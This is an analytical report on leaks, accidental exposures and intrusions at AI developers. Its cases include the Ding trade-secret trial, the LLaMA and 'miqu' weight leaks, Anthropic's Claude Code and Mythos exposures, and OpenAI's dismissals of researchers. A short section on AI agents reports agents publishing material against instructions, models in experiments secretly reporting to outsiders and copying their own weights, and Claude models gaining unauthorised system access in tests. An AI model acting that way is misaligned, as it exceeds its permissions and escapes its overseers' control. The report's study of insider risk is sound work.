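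Google might never have looked further if Ding had not promoted himself on a stage. The company had detailed records of this theft and still needed a stranger to point it out, so the number of known thefts may be lower than the number of actual thefts.

A jury took about three hours to convict Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is theft intended to benefit a foreign government. His lawyers had argued that he took notes for his own career. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm (3)* (2026) reports that they also claimed more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent. Information is legally a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it. A defence expert also thought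 it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the files.

Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions on 20 August but let the theft convictions stand. He found that no rational jury could have been sure what Ding intended towards the Chinese government at the time of the uploads. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to help Chinese state bodies dated mostly from autumn 2023. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

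On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months and the defence for three months of home confinement, according to the Vietnamese outlet Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. Ding must also pay about $189,000 to Google, as well as a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network in October.

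The convictions establish that Ding took the files, but not that a competitor got them. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the alleged trade secrets to anybody, and his lawyer told the jury that he "never used them". Spoken disclosure is harder to exclude. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked him by message to tell the company's software group about Google's internal library. Ding replied that it would be better to talk when he got back, and that the documents were confidential but the knowledge is not after someone leaves a job. Prosecutors also alleged that a video he sent to a Chinese startup programme showed him explaining Google's technology as his own. Neither episode proves that he passed on a trade secret, but he could easily have done so in either without sending a document.

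### Weights posted by people who had access

Two developers lost control of model weights after giving copies to outsiders. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It published a paper describing the architecture and training data, but shared the weights only with researchers whose applications it approved, for non-commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Anyone with enough disk space could then get the models, the largest of which took up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

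Meta said it had shared LLaMA for research, that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and that it still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, replied in June that Meta should have expected the models to spread. Nobody has publicly established who posted the link. An approved researcher would be an insider, since Meta had authorised the access, while someone who deceived Meta to get the files would be closer to a fraudster.

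Within weeks of the LLaMA leak, volunteers had adapted the models to run on ordinary computers and to follow instructions. Google's "no moat" memo, which leaked in May, attributed much of the volunteers' progress to the LLaMA leak. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, with weights that almost anyone could download and use commercially, so there was little reason to leak them.

The other case concerned Mistral, a French developer. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a Mistral model available only through the company's online service. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on Twitter that it was an old Mistral model. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The copy was quantised, meaning its numbers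 had been rounded to make the files smaller, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a company recognise its own model.

Mensch also said that Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2, which let it start working with customers quickly. This confirmed the connection that people who had examined the files already suspected. He played down the damage, saying that the company had distributed the model "quite openly" and had made progress since. Mistral had an interest in minimizing the leak, but his account fits the company's response. It did not publicly demand that Hugging Face remove the files, and Mensch jokingly suggested that the person who posted them add a credit.

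In both cases outsiders held the weights as files. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually sell access to their best models through an online service, so customers can use them without holding the weights. Those models' files are also larger. If GPT-4 has the 1.8 trillion parameters that SemiAnalysis reported, its weights at two bytes each would fill 3.6 terabytes, nearly 28 times as much as the largest LLaMA model.

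None of the well-known weight leaks involves a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind kept closed. A public release would be hard to miss, because anyone with suitable hardware could run the model and compare its answers with the official service's, but a private transfer to a rival or a government could stay hidden for years. The lack of a known case is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has posted such weights openly, but much weaker evidence that nobody has taken them. Even if no such leak has ever happened, the underlying rate could still be above zero.

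### Apple, OpenAI and the hardware files

Anyone counting leaks needs to check what the files contained, as a dispute between Apple and OpenAI shows. Apple sued on 10 July 2026, naming OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan. Apple alleges that Liu kept a company laptop, found a bug that let him still access Apple's servers, and downloaded confidential files while working at OpenAI. It also accuses Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, of asking candidates to bring unreleased components to job interviews. The Straits Times' *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’* quotes OpenAI's reply that it has "no interest in other companies’ trade secrets".

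Apple alleges that OpenAI's staff asked for specific confidential objects. xAI's complaint had no allegation of that kind; it alleged that OpenAI's staff sat through a presentation. Apple also alleges that OpenAI misled an Apple supplier about permission and had it use Apple's metal-finishing technique. The July analysis on Mondaq stresses that these are still only allegations. It adds that OpenAI can cite a 2020 case in which Apple itself successfully argued that hiring people who know a competitor's business is not misappropriation. Apple's claims don't belong in a count of leaks from AI developers, because the secrets allegedly left Apple.

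On 14 October, OpenAI made an accusation in the other direction. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus secret files to Apple* reports that OpenAI told the court a person who had spent six months there between two periods at Apple had moved more than 100 highly confidential files to a personal account before going back. OpenAI said the files included images of unreleased hardware and details of engineering, manufacturing and suppliers, and that the person had presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence for the allegations and that its policies keep new employees from using a previous employer's information. OpenAI does not claim to know how widely the files were shared. *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* (Berg, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for time to investigate and perhaps file claims of its own.

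If OpenAI is right, an insider took files from a frontier AI developer to a competitor, which is the route at issue here. But the files reportedly concern the design and manufacture of a device. They would help Apple build a competing product without revealing how OpenAI trains its models, so the case belongs in a count of all leaked files but not in a count of leaked technical secrets. A reader who saw only Berg's description of the files as being about "an unreleased artificial intelligence product" could easily misclassify the case.

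Copying, disclosure and use need separate evidence, and the strength of that evidence varies a great deal from case to case:

| Case | Copying | Disclosure to someone else | Use by the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, xAI | Alleged | Alleged, in a presentation to OpenAI | Not shown; OpenAI withdrew his job offer |
| Fraiture, xAI | Alleged | No allegation that OpenAI received the files | Not shown |
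| Ding, Google | Established by a jury; appeal pending | No evidence that he forwarded the files | Not shown |
| LLaMA, Meta | Established by the files | Established; source unidentified | Established; the public ran and adapted the models |
| "Miqu", Mistral | Confirmed by Mistral | Confirmed; a customer's employee, by Mistral's account | Established; the public ran the model |
| Former employee, OpenAI (hardware) | Alleged; Apple says it found no evidence | Alleged, including a presentation to Apple executives | Unknown; OpenAI wants to investigate |
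| Liu and Tan, Apple (hardware, not an AI developer's leak) | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged, through a supplier |

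## Accidental exposures and access through contractors and testers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, hardly appears among the technical leaks to reporters or the lawsuits over copied files. But within one week in March 2026, it made two of the largest known disclosures of a developer's technical information. News headlines called both leaks, although there is no sign that anyone at the company meant to disclose anything. Counting accidental exposures like these together with deliberate leaks gives a poor idea of how discreet a company's staff are.

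### The drafts about Claude Mythos

Anthropic publishes its blog through a content management system, a program that stores a website's text, images and documents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported for Fortune that the system made every uploaded file public unless someone set it to private. Anthropic's staff had apparently forgotten to set some files to private, so strangers could retrieve unpublished drafts.

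Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, reviewed the material at Fortune's request and counted close to 3,000 unpublished files. The number of secrets was far smaller, because many of the files were unused banners, logos and pictures for old blog posts. One had a title about an employee's parental leave, and a PDF described a retreat in the English countryside for the heads of large European companies. The technical information that made the news came from drafts of one blog post.

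The post announced a model called Claude Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) describes the draft as a web page with headings and a publication date. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model, which belonged to a new tier above Opus, until then its largest and most capable line. Anthropic wrote that the model scored "dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and was far ahead of all other models at cyber tasks. It planned to give a small group of organisations access first, so they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools.

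Almost all of this information was comparative. A competitor could learn that a larger model had brought Anthropic large gains and was expensive to run, but not how many parameters it had or how Anthropic had trained it.

Two versions of the post surfaced online the next day, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). They differed only in whether they called the model Mythos or Capybara. Whoever changed the name had missed the subtitle of the Capybara version, which still used the name Claude Mythos. Anthropic released the model in April as Claude Mythos Preview, so anyone who had relied on the Capybara version would have had the wrong name even though the document was authentic. An exposed draft is good evidence of what a company was considering, but the company can still change its mind.

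Accounts differ slightly on who found the files. Nolan wrote that Pauwels and Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, had located the documents separately. Quartz credits Nolan with identifying the data and says the two researchers assessed it for Fortune. Fortune told Anthropic about the exposure on Thursday 26 March, and the company closed public access that day. Other people may have found the files earlier without disclosing it.

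Anthropic confirmed that it was developing a general-purpose model with "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity", that early customers were testing it, and that it was the most capable model the company had built. It blamed human error in configuring an outside tool and said its own AI tools had played no part. It also described the files as early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data. Its statements to Fortune did not cover the draft's claims about the model's size or running costs. Still, Anthropic confirmed the main point within hours, whereas OpenAI has never confirmed the figures for GPT-4.

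### Claude Code's source

The other exposure involved Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Companies that keep their code private usually distribute only the finished program, not the source code their engineers wrote. On 30 March, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic released a version containing a file that let outsiders recover the source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) describes it as an internal debugging file accidentally included in a routine update. Chaofan Shou soon noticed the file and posted about it on X, and within hours people were copying and analyzing the code on the code-sharing site GitHub.

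Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leak included around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. The files contained Claude Code's harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions for using other programs and sets limits on its behaviour. Some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness rather than the model, so a competitor could study the code to improve its own product. Readers of the code also found unreleased features, including two called Kairos and autoDream, and further signs that Anthropic was preparing the Capybara model. Paz inferred from the code that Anthropic might offer a fast and a slow version, but the company had not announced this.

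The files did not include the weights of any Claude model, and Anthropic said they exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Paz was more worried that details of the company's internal systems might help skilled attackers get around its safeguards. A count of technical secrets can reasonably include the harness, since it affects how well the product works, but should list it separately from code for training models. Otherwise, someone who heard only that half a million lines had leaked might think a rival could now build Claude.

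Anthropic called the exposure "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, explained on X that "there was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated", a line ITPro used as its headline. Paz thought that someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards to save time, which Anthropic denied. If Anthropic is right, its normal process allowed the mistake, which is little more reassuring than a shortcut to someone forecasting future leaks. Nolan notes that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

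Anthropic promptly withdrew the faulty release, but users had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*. This still counts as one exposure, but it was effectively irreversible because no company can recall code from thousands of strangers.

### Why accidents need a separate count

From February 2025 to March 2026, Anthropic had three known accidental exposures, two of Claude Code and one of the Mythos drafts. Counting all three as leaks would give a rate of about 2.6 a year over those 14 months, which would be useless for judging an anonymous tip about Anthropic's next model. Judging such a tip requires knowing how often Anthropic's employees talk to outsiders, and a wrong setting in a publishing system is no evidence of that.

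Accidental exposures also have different causes from deliberate leaks. They depend on how often a company uploads files or releases software and whether its checks catch mistakes, while deliberate leaks depend on how many people know a secret and why they might reveal it. Anthropic could have exposed the Mythos drafts even if all its staff were loyal, and fixing its publishing system would not make an unhappy engineer less likely to talk to a reporter.

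Measuring leaks by the number of files would add to the confusion. Anthropic exposed more than twice as many files through one mistake as Linwei Ding took from Google, but many of Anthropic's were blog images, while Ding's included details of a supercomputer.

Accidents are also much easier to confirm. When strangers can inspect a company's files, the company gains little by denying they are genuine, and it needs to reassure customers quickly. Companies rarely respond as clearly to reports based on an employee's conversation with a reporter. A combined list of confirmed cases would therefore overrepresent accidents and make leaked claims in general look more accurate than they are.

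The number of known exposures could rise even if companies become no more careless, because more of their mistakes may be found. Nolan points out that AI coding tools can now search large collections of public files and spot patterns a person might miss.

### What data suppliers hold

Developers also share confidential material with the companies that supply their training data. Scale AI, one of the largest, pays people to write and grade examples used to train models. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale had left thousands of pages about its clients' projects in publicly accessible documents. The clients included Google, Meta and xAI, and some of the pages were marked "confidential". The pages included instructions for improving Google's chatbot, then called Bard, and prompts for training xAI's models in conversation. Scale said it was investigating and had turned off public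 sharing of documents from its systems.

Instructions of this kind are technical secrets because they show what a developer wants its model to do better and how it teaches the model to do it. A supplier exposed them by accident, and nobody at Google, Meta or xAI had to make a mistake for that to happen. The case therefore counts as one mistake, but it adds one leak to the total for each of the three developers.

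Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models' answers, lost data when hackers broke into its systems. Tom's Hardware reports that Mercor faces several class action lawsuits over personal information and that Meta has paused its contracts with the company. The attackers allegedly took about four terabytes, but readers can't tell from that figure how much of the data concerned the developers' models, or from the lawsuits whether anyone's training methods got out. The breach is an intrusion because outsiders took the data, even though the developers had trusted Mercor with their work.

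### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. It gave the model to a small group that included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access on the day Anthropic announced the programme.

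Bloomberg relied on documents and on one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. According to The Next Web, the group that accessed Mythos also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which make the claim much stronger than an unsupported tip. The group's members gather information about unreleased AI models. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reports that they had been using Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity.

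Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems run by an outside company. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company said it had so far found no breach beyond the vendor and no compromise of its own systems. These statements do not confirm that the access took place.

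Fortune (2026) relays the report that the group got in partly because one member worked for a contractor. If he used his own access to let the others in, he was an insider and the event was a leak through a contractor; if the group didn't rely on his access, it was an intrusion. Tom's Hardware also connects the group's access with information from the Mercor breach, so the event may have been a mixture of the two. Until the facts are clearer, it belongs among the alleged cases.

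This kind of access exposes less than a leaked copy of the model would. The group could learn about Mythos, an unreleased model, by giving it tasks and seeing how well it performed them. But no report suggests that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could in principle cut off the access. Meta and Mistral, by contrast, could not take back LLaMA or "miqu" once people had downloaded the files.

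According to a claim from June 2026, a tester resold access to an unreleased Anthropic model called "Oceanus". The claim remains unconfirmed and should not be counted. If true, it would be a clearer case than Mythos Preview, because a tester is an insider and selling access is deliberate. The buyers could have learned what the model did, but using it would not by itself have shown them how Anthropic built it.

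### Intrusions by outsiders

Hackers have sometimes taken the same kind of information that an insider might leak. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the break-in in April 2023. They decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

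The hacker was an outsider, so the case does not count as an insider leak. It is still relevant to judging how many disclosures stay hidden, because the public learned of it more than a year later and only through the press. Employees who told the newspaper about the intrusion made a separate disclosure, which revealed a security incident but not the designs themselves.

Researchers at Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting service, reached some of Anthropic's internal systems in the autumn of 2026. Cathedral reported its findings in early October through Anthropic's programme for paying outsiders who report security flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's AI agents had reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and messages on Slack, a workplace chat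 service.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights, that its own monitoring had detected some of the activity before it received the report, and that it had shut off access the same day. Inc. Russia, summarising the Washington Post's account, adds that the Slack messages included discussions of Anthropic's most advanced models. Such discussions can contain algorithmic insights, so technical information may have been exposed even if code and weights were not.

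Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules by failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and that Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security. Cathedral says it minimised its access to data, in line with industry practice. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI start-up Cognition, examined the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

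Outside testers count as insiders when a developer gives them access to confidential material. Cathedral's researchers could look like such testers, but their access counts here as an intrusion because permission to search for flaws does not cover reading salary records or staff messages. That holds whichever company is right about the rules. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws.

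| Event | Information that got out | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, February 2025 and March 2026 | Source code of the tool | Two accidental exposures |
| Mythos drafts, March 2026 | Name, tier and relative performance | Accidental exposure |
| Scale AI, 2025 | Training instructions and prompts from several developers | Accidental exposure at a supplier |
| Mercor, 2026 | Personal information; technical content not established | Intrusion at a supplier |
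| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Alleged leak if the contractor gave others his access; otherwise an intrusion |
| "Oceanus", June 2026 | Allegedly, use of an unreleased model | Unconfirmed; leave out |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Employees' discussions of technical designs | Intrusion |
| Cathedral and Anthropic, 2026 | Business records and staff messages | Intrusion |

### AI agents as a source of disclosure

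AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor, can also leak information. Developers give agents access to internal code and documents to work on. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had published material against instructions.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that organisations should treat such models as they treat employees with sensitive access. Their memo is about government agencies, but the reasoning applies to developers too. An agent with authorised access can misuse that access or make a mistake. They use the American government's distinction between leaks, which are deliberate disclosures to the media, and spills, which are accidental. In experiments, models have tried to report information secretly to outsiders and to copy their own weights elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues caution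 that behaviour in tests designed to provoke it doesn't show that models will act the same way in ordinary use.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Because the models were the intruders, these incidents do not count as leaks of Anthropic's own secrets.

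Disclosures by AI agents need their own category, partly because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to intend a leak. Counting them with other leaks would also distort a rate per employee, since a company could double the number of its agents without hiring anyone. But an employee who tells an agent to send a secret file to a competitor has leaked the file.

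## Employees dismissed for alleged leaking

A developer that suspects an employee of leaking can warn them, withdraw their access, sue them or dismiss them. Warnings and withdrawn access usually stay private, but dismissals are harder to hide because colleagues notice that someone has gone and reporters ask why.

The public hears of a dismissal only if the company noticed a possible leak, identified a suspect and chose to dismiss them rather than give a warning, and someone then told outsiders. Some cases drop out at every step, so there can be far more leaks than known dismissals. A company can also dismiss someone who leaked nothing. A dismissal is good evidence of a leak only if outsiders can find out what the employee allegedly disclosed and to whom, and can check it against something other than the employer's word.

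### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, April 2024

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Izmailov had also been on it before moving to reasoning research. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

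Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reports that the news of the dismissals was itself leaked, and that OpenAI had advertised for an "insider risk investigator" since at least mid-January. Two dismissals in one month could therefore reflect a more determined search for leakers as easily as an increase in leaking.

Aschenbrenner gave his side in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the alleged leak was a document he had written the year before, with ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He said he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster and sent the document to three outside researchers for comments, which he described as normal practice at OpenAI at the time. When he asked what in the document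 was confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He didn't consider this a secret, because OpenAI had publicly given the superalignment team four years to do its work.

He believed the real reason was a memo he had sent to members of the board after a serious security incident. In it, he argued that OpenAI was poorly protected against theft by foreign governments. He said OpenAI's personnel department gave him a warning for sending it, and that the company later told him the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again.

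An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". OpenAI also disputed his description of its security. It said it had dealt with the 2023 intrusion into its employee forum and had informed the board before he joined.

By his own account, Aschenbrenner gave outsiders a document from his work at OpenAI. Whether that was a leak depends on whether he had permission, which people could reasonably dispute because there was an informal custom of asking outside researchers for comments. Even if he lacked permission, the only line he says OpenAI objected to was a planning date. The published evidence supports counting his case as an alleged leak, but not as a leak of technical secrets.

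Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* lists Aschenbrenner and Izmailov among eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who left OpenAI within a few months. Aschenbrenner also appears not to have signed the staff letter that demanded Sam Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023. This background fits his suspicion that OpenAI doubted his loyalty, but it doesn't show why the company dismissed him. The case against Izmailov is even weaker, since the reports didn't say what he had allegedly leaked or to whom.

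### Korbak, Balesni and Wang, autumn 2026

The next known case at OpenAI involved three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had parted ways with three people for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* notes that OpenAI did not identify the researchers, the organisation or the information, and that one of the Journal's reporters named the three afterwards.

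OpenAI's own statement that day instead accused the three of violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" and of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Mishandling is a much broader accusation than leaking, because an employee can mishandle a secret by opening the wrong file or discussing it over an unapproved app, even if no unauthorised person ever learns it.

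The researchers had been prominent in OpenAI's safety work. Before joining the company, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. All three had publicly criticised the pace or direction of AI development. Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to slow development, but almost 400 other OpenAI employees had signed it too, so her signature alone is a weak explanation for her dismissal.

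#### The investigation

OpenAI began the inquiry within weeks of The Information's report on Astra's recurrent depth. The Journal described the inquiry in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the three had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the researchers to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed all three.

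Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to The Information and told the Journal that he never shares such information with reporters. Balesni and Korbak said that OpenAI's leaders had cited the disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them. Korbak called the disappearing-message setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The headlines of Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* are therefore more definite about the reason than OpenAI was.

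The messages no longer exist, so they can neither prove a leak nor rule one out. Greenblatt was also entitled to see some of OpenAI's confidential material, because METR, a non-profit that assesses whether people could lose control of AI systems, had hired him to help read the agents' logs for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. If Korbak discussed those logs with him over Signal, Korbak may have broken a rule about apps without disclosing anything Greenblatt was not allowed to know. Discussing Astra's architecture would have been different, because OpenAI wanted to keep its intellectual property from outside investigators.

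#### The researchers' accounts

The three answered on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had followed the working norms the company had at the time. Each described a different set of events.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to the letter, such an inquiry had no precedent, OpenAI was writing its policies while the work went on, building trust with the outside investigators required close communication, and Korbak had tried to stay within the rules. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but had given him no details and nothing in writing. He added,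 "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the true reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Greenblatt had drafted such a proposal, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He told the Journal that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. According to the letter, he also checked with his managers throughout.

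OpenAI was less specific when it dismissed Balesni. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes his post about the exit call, in which someone told him that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and replied, "I never shared company IP."

Wang said OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email account for recruiting. She said she asked the company to remove the access when she no longer needed it, nearly a year before her dismissal, but the IT department failed to do so. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own. By her account, she accidentally opened a sensitive one in September, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. She said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly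 accessing the executive's email. She also said she had not shared the message's contents with anyone.

OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, but OpenAI has not publicly explained what it did object to. The letter mentions rumours that someone had shared a memo written for the board, and the researchers said that OpenAI had never raised this with them. If Wang's account is complete, she leaked nothing, because no information reached anyone outside OpenAI.

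The three also denied being the source of The Information's article and said they did not know who was. They argued that they had no reason to leak the information, because the leak undermined their own work towards industry-wide limits on such architectures. This is somewhat persuasive, since companies negotiating over unpublished designs need to trust each other. But an employee alarmed by the technique might also have wanted the public to know about it, so motive alone is weak evidence. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of them of being the source.

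#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's research leaders responded on X on 9 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes their note, in which they wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and didn't believe a public argument would resolve anything.

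They insisted that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They wrote that OpenAI encourages critical debate about safety, forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They praised the researchers' contributions and agreed with the letter that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to commit to keeping models monitorable. They also promised to complete contracts with outside assessors within weeks. According to The Hans India, the company later cited a "pattern of misconduct", again without giving details.

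Both sides could be telling the truth as they see it. OpenAI may have found something in its logs or on the phones that the researchers left out of the letter or do not regard as wrong. The researchers may have relied on informal permission that the security team did not know about or did not accept. Outsiders cannot test either possibility, because OpenAI has published none of its evidence and the researchers said they never received a written explanation.

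thezvi argued that outsiders had good reason to doubt OpenAI given its record, but also accepted that an employer may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal. He suggested that the Aschenbrenner case may have made OpenAI more reticent. Aschenbrenner said the company had told him exactly what he was accused of, and when he repeated it in public OpenAI looked worse. A vague explanation is therefore weak evidence of a pretext, since a company with solid grounds might give one too.

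#### What happened afterwards

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of 13 November. A detailed answer would be the best evidence yet of whether any leak took place. OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly, and the researchers are not known to have filed a lawsuit that would force it to produce its evidence.

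California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, not the dismissals. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. A court could decide these claims without determining why three employees were dismissed.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. But in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists METR among them. This weakens the theory that OpenAI dismissed the researchers to keep auditors out, though it could still have wanted to remove three critics from its staff.

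The new agreements also limit what assessors can do with employees' information. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, another of the four, cannot publish findings based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. Written terms like these make a leak easier to recognise. Anthropic set a similar limit in its work with METR, telling employees to share information with METR's staff but excluding some categories, such as model architectures, because of their high risk of leaking.

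### Dismissals at Meta, Google and xAI

Meta has announced the largest group of dismissals. In February 2025 the company told The Verge that, after an investigation, it had dismissed roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. The press had recently reported remarks by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at a staff meeting. Meta did not name the dismissed employees or specify what any of them had disclosed.

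Meta had about 74,000 employees at the time, so the 20 it dismissed were about one in 3,700. This rate doesn't show how often AI researchers leak technical secrets, because most of Meta's staff work on social networks, advertising and other products. The 20 may have leaked product plans or meeting notes unrelated to AI models.

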